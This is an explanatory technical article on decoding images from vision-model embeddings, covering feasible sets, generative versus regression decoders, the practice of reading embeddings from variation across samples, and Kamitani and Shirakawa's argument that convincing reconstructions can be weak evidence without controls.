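# Decoded images of embeddings: telling what the embedding contains from what the decoder invents

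## How an image is decoded from an embedding, and where its details can come from

Many computer-vision systems begin by using a network called an encoder to turn an image x into a list of numbers, the image's embedding z. Later stages of the system use only z, not the pixels, to sort photographs by subject, search for similar pictures or choose a robot's next movement. People can't interpret an embedding by reading its numbers, so researchers often train a second network, a decoder, to produce an image from z. They train the decoder after the encoder is finished, and they keep the encoder frozen, so its internal settings don't change while the decoder learns.

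A decoder has to fill in every pixel, even where the embedding holds no information about that part of the scene. If an embedding records little more than a bird on a lawn, the decoded image will still have feathers, blades of grass and a direction of light. These details come mostly from what the decoder learned about images in general during training. A decoded image therefore mixes details from the embedding with details typical of images in general, and nothing in the image marks which are which.

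How much the decoder has to add depends partly on the size of the embedding. Some encoders return a single vector. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) decoded vectors of 2,048 numbers into images of 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image had 96 times as many numbers as its vector. The gap is wider in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when an agent such as a robot acts. Its encoder reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers, one for every 784 colour values. Other encoders return a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) decoded grids of 256 vectors with 768 numbers each,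 which is the same number of values as in a 256-by-256 colour image.

### Why many images share one embedding

An encoder usually maps many different images to the same embedding or to nearly identical ones. The feasible set of an embedding z is the set of all realistic images that the encoder maps to within a stated tolerance of z. The definition includes a tolerance because two photographs seldom have exactly the same embedding.

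Some possible frames must share an embedding, because there are far more possible frames than possible embeddings. At 32 bits a number, the 192 numbers in a *LeWorldModel* embedding take 6,144 bits, while an uncompressed frame takes about 1.2 million. This count doesn't show that realistic frames must share embeddings, though, since nearly all possible frames are meaningless static and the feasible set contains only realistic images. In a simple simulated world with a few moving parts, 192 numbers could be plenty.

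What an embedding contains depends more on what the encoder learned to keep than on the embedding's size. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) show this with images of one lopsided triangle on a blank canvas. The triangle had a position (two numbers) and an orientation (one number), and the embedding had 64 numbers, ample room for all three. They trained the encoder together with a network that inferred, from two successive embeddings, which action had moved the triangle. When the actions included both shifts and turns, the embedding kept position and orientation. When the actions included only shifts, and the triangle turned at random, the embedding kept position but lost orientation, so all orientations at a given position belonged to one feasible set. With no actions, the encoder gave nearly the same embedding for every frame, so the feasible set included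 every possible image of the triangle.

How much detail can be recovered also depends on which part of the encoder's output reaches the decoder. Zheng and colleagues' reconstructions from full grids were as good as or better than those of a standard image-compression network. But researchers often pool a grid, averaging its vectors into one, before they decode it. Pooling can merge feasible sets but never split them, because images with the same grid always have the same average, and images with different grids can too. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes recovering an image from a single global vector as an "underdetermined inverse problem", meaning that many answers fit the data equally well. The vector keeps the general content of the scene but loses much of the spatial detail needed for a pixel-accurate copy.

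### Bayes' rule for decoding

If many images fit z, the most that a decoder can offer is a probability for each. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(x|z) ∝ p(z|x) p(x)

The left side is the probability that the original image was x, given the embedding z. On the right, the prior p(x) is how probable x is among images in general, and p(z|x) is the probability that the encoder outputs z when it receives x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side must be rescaled to make the probabilities add up to one.

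For an ordinary encoder p(z|x) is very simple. The encoder involves no chance, so p(z|x) is 1 if x belongs to the feasible set and 0 if it does not (taking the tolerance as exact). Multiplying by it strikes out every image outside the feasible set and leaves the rest in their original proportions. For any two feasible images x₁ and x₂,

p(x₁|z) / p(x₂|z) = p(x₁) / p(x₂).

The embedding does not appear on the right-hand side. It determines which images are possible, but not how likely each is relative to the others. If one possible image is nine times as common as another among images in general, an ideal decoder produces it nine times as often.

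In practice, the prior p(x) is whatever the decoder has learned about images, apart from any particular embedding. A decoder trained on videos of robot arms has a different prior from one trained on holiday photographs, so the two can turn the same embedding into different pictures. The separation between prior and embedding is especially clear in the work of Chen and colleagues, who started from a diffusion model that could already produce realistic images from text prompts. They adjusted only the parts that take in the prompt, so that the model would accept embeddings instead. The decoder had therefore learned nearly all it knew about images before it received any embeddings.

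None of this adds information about the original. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue in *Phantom Evidence* (2026) that processing data after they are recorded cannot add any information about the thing they record. This also applies when a decoder that receives only z produces a sharper or more detailed picture.

Bayes' rule also lets us define "encoded". An attribute of the image, such as the presence of a dog, is encoded if knowing z changes its probability from its prior value. If 10% of all images contain a dog, and 10% of the feasible images do too, then z does not encode the presence of a dog, no matter how often dogs appear in the decoded images.

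### Training the two kinds of decoder

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, so the decoder has to learn p(x|z) from examples. Researchers run the frozen encoder over a large collection of images and obtain a pair (x, z) for each. They use these pairs differently depending on the kind of decoder they want.

A generative decoder draws random realistic images from its estimate of p(x|z). The usual choice today is a diffusion model, which learns by estimating noise. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give a clear account of the procedure for a frozen encoder. For each pair, the training program picks a noise level t at random, draws a field of random noise ε as large as the image, and mixes the two:

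x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As a_t falls from near 1 to near 0, the noisy image x_t goes from almost untouched to almost pure noise. The decoder receives x_t, the noise level t and the embedding z, and estimates the noise ε. Training adjusts the decoder to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

Over many repetitions, the decoder learns to use z where it helps. When the noise level is low, z adds little because most of the picture is still visible in x_t, but when high noise leaves only faint traces, z is the best available clue to what the image shows.

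Decoding an embedding runs this process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the decoder estimates the noise, using the same z every time, and the program removes a small part of it. The first estimate corresponds to a blurred average over the whole feasible set. But each step moves the image only slightly toward the current average, and random variations in the noise push it toward some of the feasible images. The next estimate therefore averages over a narrower group, and this continues until a single image is left.

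Running the decoder again with the same z and fresh noise produces a different image. Researchers use this to draw several samples from one embedding, as *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) did. A sample also need not match the original. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) gave a diffusion decoder only the embeddings that a model had predicted for hidden parts of a video, and the researchers did not expect an exact match.

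One can also hold the noise fixed and vary the embedding. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, did this with a model that can make several predictions for the hidden part of an image. They decoded five predictions from the same starting noise, so any difference among the pictures had to come from the predictions. Even with the noise fixed, the decoder still fills in whatever each prediction lacks.

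A regression decoder uses no noise, so the same z always gives the same image. It takes z, outputs a whole image in one pass, and learns by reducing the squared difference between its pixels and those of the original. The frame decoders in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *DINO-WM* (2024) are both regression decoders.

Both methods use squared error, but a regression decoder produces its image in a single step, and this changes the result. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the feasible images and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder outputs either black or white, its squared error is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. If it outputs mid-grey (0.5), its squared error is always 0.25, so training favours grey. The same holds at every pixel, so the best possible regression decoder outputs the average of the feasible images, weighted by p(x|z).

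In the triangle world, Ivashkov and colleagues trained a decoder on each of their frozen encoders. When the encoder had kept position and orientation, the decoder produced a sharp triangle pointing the right way. When the encoder had kept only position, the decoder produced a soft, roughly symmetrical blob in the right place, an average over all the directions the triangle might have pointed. When the encoder had kept nothing, the decoder produced a faint smear where triangles tend to be, which is the average of the prior.

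Some decoders fall between the two kinds. Zheng and colleagues' decoder returns one image per embedding, but it was trained to reduce more than pixel error. Its training also compared images by the features that a second network extracted from them, and penalised output that a third network could tell apart from real photographs. Such a decoder gives the same picture every time, but it can still add detail, because its training pushes it toward realistic texture where z supplies none.

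### Five possible sources of a detail

Imagine that an embedding records a kitchen seen from the doorway, and a generative decoder turns it into a picture. Any detail in the picture has one of these sources, or a combination of them:

- The embedding fixes it. Every feasible image shows a kitchen, so every correct sample does.
- Something else in the embedding makes it likely. The embedding has no record of a kettle, but kitchens often contain kettles, and one appears on the counter.
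- It is typical of all images. Light falls from above in most photographs, and the decoder would draw it that way for almost any embedding.
- Chance decided it. The kettle's spout could point left or right, and the starting noise happened to lead to left.
- The decoder made an error. The counter has a warped edge that no feasible image has, or the picture lacks something that the embedding does fix.

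The last item covers omissions, which are easy to overlook, as well as additions. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tracked the reconstruction of a single unseen frame while a decoder learned from frozen embeddings. The reconstruction grew steadily more accurate. Because the encoder did not change, any detail that was missing from the early reconstructions but correct in the later ones had been available in the embedding from the start. Decoder size also matters. When Zheng and colleagues switched to a larger decoder with the same encoder, their measure of the statistical distance between reconstructions and real images fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

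A deeper cause of errors is that a rich embedding normally comes with only one training image, as Bordes and colleagues point out. A decoder that works from the label "dog" can learn from thousands of dogs, but one that works from 2,048 precise numbers has a single example for each setting. The training data never include a complete feasible set, so the decoder has to estimate one from images with nearby embeddings. Its p(x|z) is therefore an approximation even after long training, and probably a poor one for embeddings unlike any in the training set. Zheng and colleagues had a version of this problem with embeddings generated by another network, and countered it by adding noise to the embeddings during decoder training.

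A hallucinated detail is a realistic detail in a decoded image that the embedding does not determine. The kettle, the direction of its spout and the light from above are all hallucinated. The warped counter is not, because it is visibly wrong and a viewer can discount it. A detail can be both encoded and hallucinated. Knowing that the room is a kitchen raises the probability of a kettle, so by the definition above the presence of a kettle is encoded. The particular kettle in the picture is still hallucinated, because some of the feasible kitchens have none.

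### Models that have no pixel decoder of their own

These distinctions matter most for encoders and world models that learn without producing images. A large family of them, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), learns to predict the embedding of a hidden or future part of a scene rather than its pixels. These models don't have to capture every visual detail, but people can't directly see what they have represented, so researchers add a decoder afterwards. *LeWorldModel* uses its decoder only for diagnosis, and the model plans without it. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), decoders trained on frozen embeddings help researchers judge whether a model has kept the positions of a robot and the objects it handles. *V-JEPA 2* takes a decoder trained only on embeddings of real frames and applies it to embeddings that its world model predicted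 for future frames. An odd detail in the resulting pictures may come from the prediction or from the decoder. Someone who sees a robot's gripper at a definite angle may conclude that the model represents the angle and trust a plan that depends on it, which would be unjustified if the decoder supplied the angle.

### The swan and duck example

Suppose half the pictures in a set show a swan and half show a duck. Water appears behind 90% of the swans and 50% of the ducks. For both species, the sky is clear in 95% of the pictures and the bird's head faces left in 50%. The encoder records only the species, so the embedding z has two possible values, "swan" and "duck".

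| | All pictures | Swan pictures | Duck pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is a swan | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Water in the background | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Clear sky | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Head facing left | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 70% for water follows from the other two figures in its row, because swans with water make up 45% of the whole set and ducks with water make up 25%. The feasible set of "swan" is all the swan pictures.

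An ideal generative decoder is one that has learned these frequencies exactly and makes no errors. Conditional samples are the images it produces when given the embedding. Given "swan", it would produce a swan every time, with water in 90% of the samples, a clear sky in 95% and the head facing left in 50%. Unconditional samples are the images it produces without the embedding, or with the embeddings of other, randomly picked images in its place. Their frequencies would match those of the whole set: a swan in 50% of the samples, water in 70%, a clear sky in 95% and the head facing left in 50%.

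## The view that whatever stays the same across samples is encoded

On this view, someone who has the embedding "swan" could find out what the encoder records by decoding it several times and comparing the pictures. If the species is the same in every picture but the direction of the head varies, the embedding must specify the species and not the direction of the head.

Bordes and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method for reading embeddings. They write that "Common/stable aspects among a set of generated images reveal what is encoded" and that the embedding lacks the aspects that vary. The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, under which an ideal decoder samples from the whole feasible set and nothing outside it.

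A few samples are often enough to show that an aspect varies. One of the main comparisons by Bordes and colleagues used seven per embedding. In seven "swan" samples, the chance that all the heads face the same way is 1 in 64, so the viewer will almost certainly notice that the direction varies. Aspects that come out the same way in most samples are harder to judge. Water appears in all seven samples 48% of the time, and a clear sky 70% of the time, although the embedding encodes the water and does not affect the sky. Only a comparison with unconditional samples could distinguish the two cases.

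### Why one picture per embedding was not enough

Researchers had been turning embeddings back into pictures for years, but they made only one picture for each embedding. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) adjusted an image until the network's internal response to it matched a given target. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a regression decoder, which produced blurrier pictures from deeper layers. In a second paper, they also rewarded realism in training, and the pictures became much sharper.

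Blur in a decoded image is a sign that the network lost information, but it doesn't identify what was lost. A sharp image gives no such sign, so if it shows a swan facing left, the viewer can't tell whether the direction came from the embedding or the decoder.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, drew many images from each embedding. For every layer of a small image classifier, they trained a PixelCNN++, a network that draws an image one pixel at a time, basing each pixel on those already drawn and on the layer's output. With small colour photographs, samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original. Samples from the third layer varied much more, but they kept the original's colours and the general structure of its objects.

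Nash and colleagues showed this most clearly with handwritten digits, which they had moved, rotated and stretched at random on a larger canvas. One of their classifiers kept only the strongest response of each feature across all positions, so its embeddings held little information about where the digit was. A regression decoder turned these embeddings into a blur. The samples from PixelCNN++ showed sharp digits in different places, always with the original's handwriting style and rotation. The classifier had lost the position but kept the style and rotation, which Nash and colleagues point out nobody could have learned from the blur.

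PixelCNN++ was of little use for large photographs. Bordes and colleagues note that most papers applied it to images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

### How the representation-conditioned diffusion model works

Bordes and colleagues replaced PixelCNN++ with a diffusion model and called the result RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model). They started from the Ablated Diffusion Model (ADM), an image generator that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021. ADM is built around a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image in stages, enlarges it again and outputs an estimate of the noise. RCDM keeps this design but changes how outside information enters the network.

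First, a single layer compresses the embedding z from 2,048 numbers to 512. The compressed vector then goes to each residual block, the U-Net's repeated building unit, and acts there through batch normalisation. This is a standard operation that puts each channel of a network's intermediate values on a common scale. It subtracts the channel's mean μ from each value a and divides by the standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a number γ and adds a number β:

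output = γ(z) · (a − μ)/σ + β(z)

After training, an ordinary network uses the same γ and β for every image. In RCDM they depend on z, so the embedding can strengthen or weaken each channel throughout the U-Net. Bordes and colleagues also tried feeding a compressed embedding into ADM's class-label input in place of the label, and saw no difference in the pictures.

RCDM uses neither labels nor classifier guidance, a technique in which a second network pushes each denoising step toward images that it can classify confidently. It omits guidance partly because guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, and retraining the self-supervised encoders for this would have taken too much compute. The omission also suits the rule that whatever stays the same across samples is encoded, because guidance favours the most probable images and so would tend to make the samples more alike than the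 embedding requires.

Too much variety among samples would be just as misleading. An earlier generator, IC-GAN, also took embeddings as input, but it learned to produce images like any of the original image's nearest neighbours (up to 50), so its samples can differ in ways that the embedding rules out. RCDM learns from each embedding paired only with its own image, and Bordes and colleagues re-encoded its samples and found that they stayed close to the original embedding.

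Every kind of embedding needs its own RCDM, so when two encoders give different-looking samples, the comparison is between two encoder-decoder pairs, even if the decoders have the same design.

### What the samples showed

Most of the encoders in the study were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels. During training, a program makes altered copies of a photograph by cropping it, changing its colours or turning it grey, and rewards the encoder for giving the copies similar embeddings. Many researchers therefore assumed that the trained encoder would ignore such changes.

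During training, these encoders consist of a backbone, here a ResNet-50 network that outputs 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network called the projector, which transforms those numbers further. The reward applies to the projector's output, but users normally discard the projector after training because the backbone's output works better for tasks such as classification. It was unclear why the backbone's output works better.

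Bordes and colleagues trained separate decoders for the backbone and projector outputs of several self-supervised models, then drew samples for the same photograph of an animal. The backbone samples closely resembled each other and the original, including the animal's size and pose. The projector samples varied far more, and some showed a different class of object. This suggested that most of the information loss happens in the projector, while the backbone keeps details that later tasks can use.

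A test with labels also supported the rule. The researchers trained linear probes, simple models that had to name the object in a photograph from its embedding alone. Across four models, the probes were right 69% to 75% of the time with backbone embeddings and 61% to 65% with projector embeddings, and the gap ranged from 7.9 to 10.1 percentage points. This is good evidence because the probes don't use a decoder, but it is fairly coarse. It confirms that the projector loses information about object classes, but the test didn't cover pose, size or background.

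In another experiment, the researchers shifted a photograph vertically, zoomed in and out, turned it grey or altered its colours, and drew three samples from the embedding of each version. Samples from backbone embeddings reflected the changes in scale, greyscale and background colour, although training had rewarded the model for ignoring such changes. Samples from projector embeddings still reflected changes in scale, but not in greyscale or background colour. Barlow Twins, one of the self-supervised models, was a partial exception, because its projector samples looked much like its backbone samples but were less sensitive to colour.

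This experiment depends less on the quality of the decoder than repeated sampling does. The decoder receives only z, so if its pictures reliably turn grey when the photograph does, z must have changed, even if the decoder invents unrealistic backgrounds. A failure to follow a change in the photograph is weaker evidence. Samples from the backbone embeddings did not follow the vertical shift, which could mean that the embeddings had lost the position or that the decoder did not use it. A loss is plausible because ResNet-50 ends by averaging its features over all positions.

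The researchers also compared self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. The samples from the supervised encoder varied more in background and style, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to keep little beyond the class. The supervised encoder was also easier to fool. When the researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog to mislead a classifier, the decoder drew a lion from the supervised embedding. It kept drawing dogs from the self-supervised embeddings until the changes were large enough for a person to see.

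Finally, Bordes and colleagues edited embeddings. They took the embedding of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and looked up its nearest neighbours, only one of which showed a clothed dog. They found the numbers that were most often non-zero among these neighbours and set them to zero in the original embedding. The decoder then drew various clothes without a dog. When they replaced those numbers with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, the decoder drew that dog wearing clothes.

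The pictures suggest that different numbers in the embedding encode the dog and the clothes. But the same procedure on another photograph removed the background and kept the dog, so a researcher has to look at the pictures to learn what the edit removed. There may also be no real photograph whose embedding has so many zeros in those places. The edited embedding's feasible set would then be empty, and what stays the same across the samples would partly reflect how the decoder handles an input unlike any in its training data.

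### What the method can find without labels

A linear probe needs labelled examples of every attribute it tests, and somebody has to think of the attribute first. Drawing samples requires neither, because the decoder can learn from any large collection of images and a viewer may notice an attribute that nobody thought to test.

Bordes and colleagues trained a model using only cropped copies of images, without the usual changes of colour. A linear probe on its embeddings reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. These scores showed a problem but not its cause. Samples drawn from the embedding of a guitar had the guitar's colours but none of its shape, which supported the researchers' suspicion that the model had learned to recognise colours and textures.

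They also decoded one model at three points in its training. After one pass through the training images, the embedding of a parrot produced vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes were clearer. A test for parrots would have recorded the early result only as an error, but the pictures showed that the embedding had kept the bird's colours and not its shape.

In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) edited faces by adding the average embedding of bald people to the embedding of another face. Unexpectedly, the edit could make the person male as well as bald, because most of the bald people in the data were men. A probe for baldness would not have revealed that the two attributes changed together.

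The drawback of this openness is that the viewer decides which aspects to compare, usually from a few photographs, and can easily miss a subtle one.

### How other researchers used the rule

The rule spread quickly, at first through its inventors. Bordes and Vincent co-authored *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022), in which the team trained an encoder called MSN to give a photograph the same embedding with or without some of its patches. They then hid 70% of a photograph's patches, computed the embedding and drew samples from it. The kind of object stayed the same across samples, while background, pose and lighting varied. The team described the rule in terms of invariance, writing that the qualities that vary "represent information that the pre-trained representation is invariant to".

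*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, which introduced the image model I-JEPA, states this view in wording that later papers copied: "Qualities that are common across samples represent information that is contained" in the representation, and qualities that vary represent information that is not. The researchers decoded I-JEPA's predictions for hidden parts of photographs. The samples shared large features, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car in the correct pose, but differed in fine detail and background, so the researchers concluded that the predictor discards those.

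The experiment doesn't establish this conclusion, because the decoder received an average of the predicted vectors, and averaging may itself have removed the detail. A similar doubt applies to their comparison of I-JEPA's encoder with MSN. MSN's samples varied more in the pose, size and number of objects, which they took as a sign that MSN discards much of the local structure. But the I-JEPA decoder received an average over patches, while the MSN decoder received the encoder's own output, and the two encoders differed in size.

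*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* applied the rule to V-JEPA, a related model for video, but stated only the part about qualities the samples share. The samples showed various objects in various places, moving consistently from frame to frame. The researchers took this as evidence that the predictor correctly captures uncertainty about position. The rule supports only the weaker claim that the prediction does not specify the position.

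By 2025 the rule had become standard wording. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model for Accurate Zero-Shot Composed Image* (2025) repeats both halves almost word for word in its appendix, for an image search system.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues reversed the method by fixing the starting noise and varying the predictions. Their pictures differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in predictable ones such as sky or grass, by a standard measure of visual difference. They concluded that the model varies its predictions where the scene is truly uncertain. That is plausible, but a decoder may also draw sky in much the same way whatever prediction it receives, which would widen the gap.

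### Newer decoders

Some recent work has moved away from comparing samples. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion, without further training. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture, runs this estimate through the encoder, and adjusts the step to bring the resulting embedding closer to the target.

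They compared this method with RCDM on 200 photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The average squared distance from the target embedding was 8.6 for their pictures and 277 for RCDM's. Their method works by reducing this distance, so it was bound to do well on this measure. A comparison between RCDM's pictures and real photographs is more informative. The nearest photograph in a large collection was at an average squared distance of 71, so RCDM's pictures were typically further from the target than an existing photograph of something else.

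Shirahama and colleagues kept only the closest picture from each run, so they could not see which aspects vary between runs. One of their pictures showed a wolf with a broken body, and they suggested that the encoder might capture little about anatomy. Several pictures from the same embedding would help to tell whether the embedding left the anatomy unspecified or the generator made an error. But each picture took almost two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so seven would take about 17 hours.

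In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) also used a decoder that can draw many images, but gave it the encoder's whole grid of vectors. They froze a version of Stable Diffusion and attached a trainable copy of some of its parts. The copy takes in the grid and adds corrections to the frozen model's calculations. For comparison, they trained other decoders of the same design on pooled grids.

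Neukirch and colleagues decoded 10,000 photographs once for each of three image classifiers, then ran each decoded picture through the same classifier. When the decoder received the full grid, the classifier's top label for the original photograph was among its top five for the decoded picture in 87% to 95% of cases. With pooled grids, this fell to 42% to 47%. They called the pooled samples "unreliable for investigations of structural properties of models".

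Pooling can't have destroyed the information about the object's class, because these classifiers make their own predictions from the pooled vector. An ideal decoder would produce only pictures with nearly the same pooled vector, so the classifier would nearly always give them the same label. Much of the failure must therefore lie with the decoder. If the class changed across repeated samples from it, the rule would wrongly count the class as lost.

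These decoders also used guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the decoder's inputs and usually makes the samples less varied. Neukirch and colleagues chose its strength to make the pictures realistic, and used much stronger guidance for the pooled decoders than for the others. This was sensible for that purpose, but it could make an aspect of the picture look stable across samples when the embedding doesn't specify it.

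### What the rule assumes about the decoder

The rule that constant aspects are encoded and varying ones are lost assumes that the decoder's samples follow the true p(x|z). If the decoder doesn't use some of the information in z, an encoded aspect can vary across samples and seem lost. An aspect that z leaves open can also seem encoded, because it stays the same when the decoder samples from too narrow a range.

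Bordes and colleagues ran into the first problem with colour-coded maps of street scenes. An RCDM trained on ordinary photographs reproduced these maps poorly, as if the encoder had missed most of their content. The researchers then trained a new RCDM on such maps without changing the encoder, and its pictures almost matched the originals, so the embedding had contained the information. They advise training or adjusting the decoder on the kind of images under study.

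That advice makes a good match more likely but does not establish one. Nash and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem with their own decoders: "we don't know how well a given model represents the true density". Anyone who infers what an embedding contains from what stays the same and what varies across samples has to assume that the match is close enough.

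## The view that a convincing image proves nothing without a control

Suppose someone decodes the embedding of a photograph and gets a sharp picture of a swan on a lake, much like the original. Before concluding that the embedding records the swan and the lake, Kamitani and Shirakawa would ask how often the decoder produces such a picture when its input carries no information about the original. If it nearly always does, the resemblance is almost no evidence of what the embedding contains.

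Both researchers study how to reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain scans. There, brain activity takes the place of the embedding, and image generators have recently made the reconstructions far more realistic. Their argument applies to any convincing output of generative AI, but their numerical example uses reconstructed images.

### The likelihood ratio

The argument involves two claims about a picture. T, for "target", is the claim that the picture carries information from the thing it is supposed to show. For a decoded embedding, T means that the details in question came from the embedding z and not just from the decoder's prior. C, for "convincing", is the claim that the picture passes whatever test the viewer applies, such as looking realistic or resembling the original. The viewer observes that C is true but wants to know whether T is true.

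Bayes' rule gives the probability of T once the viewer has seen C, and it gives the probability of "not T" in the same way. Dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of C and leaves

Pr(T|C) / Pr(not T|C) = [Pr(T) / Pr(not T)] × [Pr(C|T) / Pr(C|not T)]

The left side is the odds of T after seeing the picture, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which seeing the picture changes those odds. Its numerator is usually close to 1, because a picture that carries information from its target tends to look convincing. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the denominator, the probability of a convincing picture when the target contributed nothing.

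A strong prior raises this denominator. A decoder that has learned what photographs look like will draw a realistic one from almost any input, so realistic pictures become nearly as common without the target as with it. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, point out that realism used to deserve more trust, because when realistic pictures were very hard to produce from brain activity, a method that produced one had probably captured something real. Diffusion models have made them easy to produce, but many viewers still reason as if it were hard.

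Kamitani and Shirakawa use assumed values to compare two tests of a decoded picture. The first is whether the picture looks realistic, which a genuine reconstruction passes with probability 0.95 and a spurious one with probability 0.90, a ratio of 1.06. The second is whether someone can use the picture to pick the original out of 100 candidates. There the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90. Someone who was 50% sure that the reconstruction was genuine would become 51% sure if it passed only the first test, and 99% sure if it passed only the second.

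### The effective number of options

Kamitani and Shirakawa also try to explain why people overrate convincing pictures. A viewer imagines a vast number N of pictures that the decoder could have produced, and assumes that a good one would turn up by luck only once in N attempts. But the decoder doesn't choose evenly among all those pictures. It concentrates on a small part of them, and that part looks convincing. They define the effective number of options as

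k_eff = 1 / Pr(C|not T)

for a single output, before anyone selects among several. Their illustrative values are N = 1,000,000 and k_eff = 50, so a decoder with no information about the target still produces a convincing picture once in every 50 attempts. If a genuine reconstruction passes with probability 0.9, the viewer believes the likelihood ratio to be 900,000, but it is only 45. The viewer has overrated it by a factor of N/k_eff, or 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the logarithm of this factor phantom evidence:

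log₁₀(N / k_eff) = log₁₀(20,000) ≈ 4.3

The 0.9 cancels out, so phantom evidence doesn't depend on how often genuine reconstructions succeed. The true likelihood ratio can't exceed k_eff, because its numerator is at most 1. Higher resolution increases N, since more pixels allow more imaginable pictures, but it doesn't increase k_eff, so the picture becomes more impressive without becoming better evidence.

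### Why a sharper picture adds no evidence

Decoding can't add information about the original image x, because of a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. If I(x; y) stands for the average amount of information that y provides about x, then

I(x; z) ≥ I(x; picture) ≥ I(x; judgement)

as long as each step, from image to embedding to picture to judgement, uses only the result of the step before, plus random noise that has nothing to do with x. A better decoder can bring the second quantity closer to the first, but never above it.

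*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this with pictures shrunk to low resolution. The researchers added or removed details in a picture, after stripping out the part of each detail that would survive the shrinking. In one example, this changed the condition of some buildings. Both versions looked realistic and had practically the same low-resolution copy, so no decoder could tell from the copy what condition the buildings were in. In another example, the researchers tried to remove some houses the same way but only managed to blur them, because the houses left too clear a trace in the low-resolution copy. Any decoder whose output matches that copy will draw a similar structure there, so a viewer can trust it. But a sharp picture of the buildings would look just as trustworthy as a sharp picture of the houses.

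### Selection and leakage

Researchers often produce several pictures and show the best. If a picture looks convincing by luck with probability 1/k_eff, and a researcher makes m independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/k_eff)^m

With k_eff = 50 and 20 attempts, the chance of getting at least one convincing picture when the target contributed nothing is 33%. Kamitani and Shirakawa keep the numerator of the likelihood ratio at 0.9, so the ratio falls from 45 for a single attempt to 2.7. After 35 attempts, the chance of a convincing picture without any contribution from the target exceeds 50%.

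Keeping only the best of several samples makes a match weaker evidence, as the swans and ducks show. Suppose the original shows a swan facing left. Without the embedding, a single sample matches in both species and direction 25% of the time. If someone draws five samples and keeps the one most like the original, the chance of a full match rises to 76%. With the embedding, the figures are 50% and 97%. The likelihood ratio for a full match therefore falls from 2 with one sample to 1.3 with the best of five.

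Choosing a picture by its similarity to the original also adds information about the original, because the person choosing can see it. This information bypasses the embedding, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits how much the selected picture can reveal about the original.

Information can also bypass the embedding through leakage, which occurs when test data influence the training or the scoring. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis they did with colleagues, which built pictures to match features predicted from brain activity. The features came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the pictures were then scored with CLIP features too. The correct original beat a randomly chosen alternative about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, but a comparison of pixels was close to chance. The high score mainly confirmed that the program had matched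 the pictures to CLIP features, as it was built to do.

### The experiment with shuffled brain data

Shirakawa and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of selection. They examined Takagi and Nishimoto's 2023 method for reconstructing photographs from the brain activity of people looking at them. The method uses regression to predict two sets of features from the brain data, one describing the photograph's rough appearance and the other describing its content as a caption would. Stable Diffusion then turns both sets into a picture. Takagi and Nishimoto made five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one that image-recognition networks rated most similar to it.

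To find out how much this selection contributed, Shirakawa and colleagues destroyed the information in the brain data. The data formed a table with a row for each test photograph and a column for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They shuffled each column separately, so that a row no longer matched any photograph. They then passed the shuffled data to the regressions, already trained on real data, and again kept the best of five pictures.

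The first test used shuffled data only for the rough appearance and left the caption features intact. The selected pictures looked plausible. A second test used shuffled data for both and still produced convincing pictures, although the input contained no information about which photograph the person had seen.

They traced this to a lack of variety in the dataset. Its photographs fell into about 40 clusters, most of which could easily be named in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the training and test photographs came largely from the same clusters. The regressions had learned to give outputs close to those clusters whatever the input, so a few attempts could produce something like a test photograph. The method did much worse on a second dataset, whose test images came from different categories from the training images. When the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the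 method still produced a realistic picture of something else.

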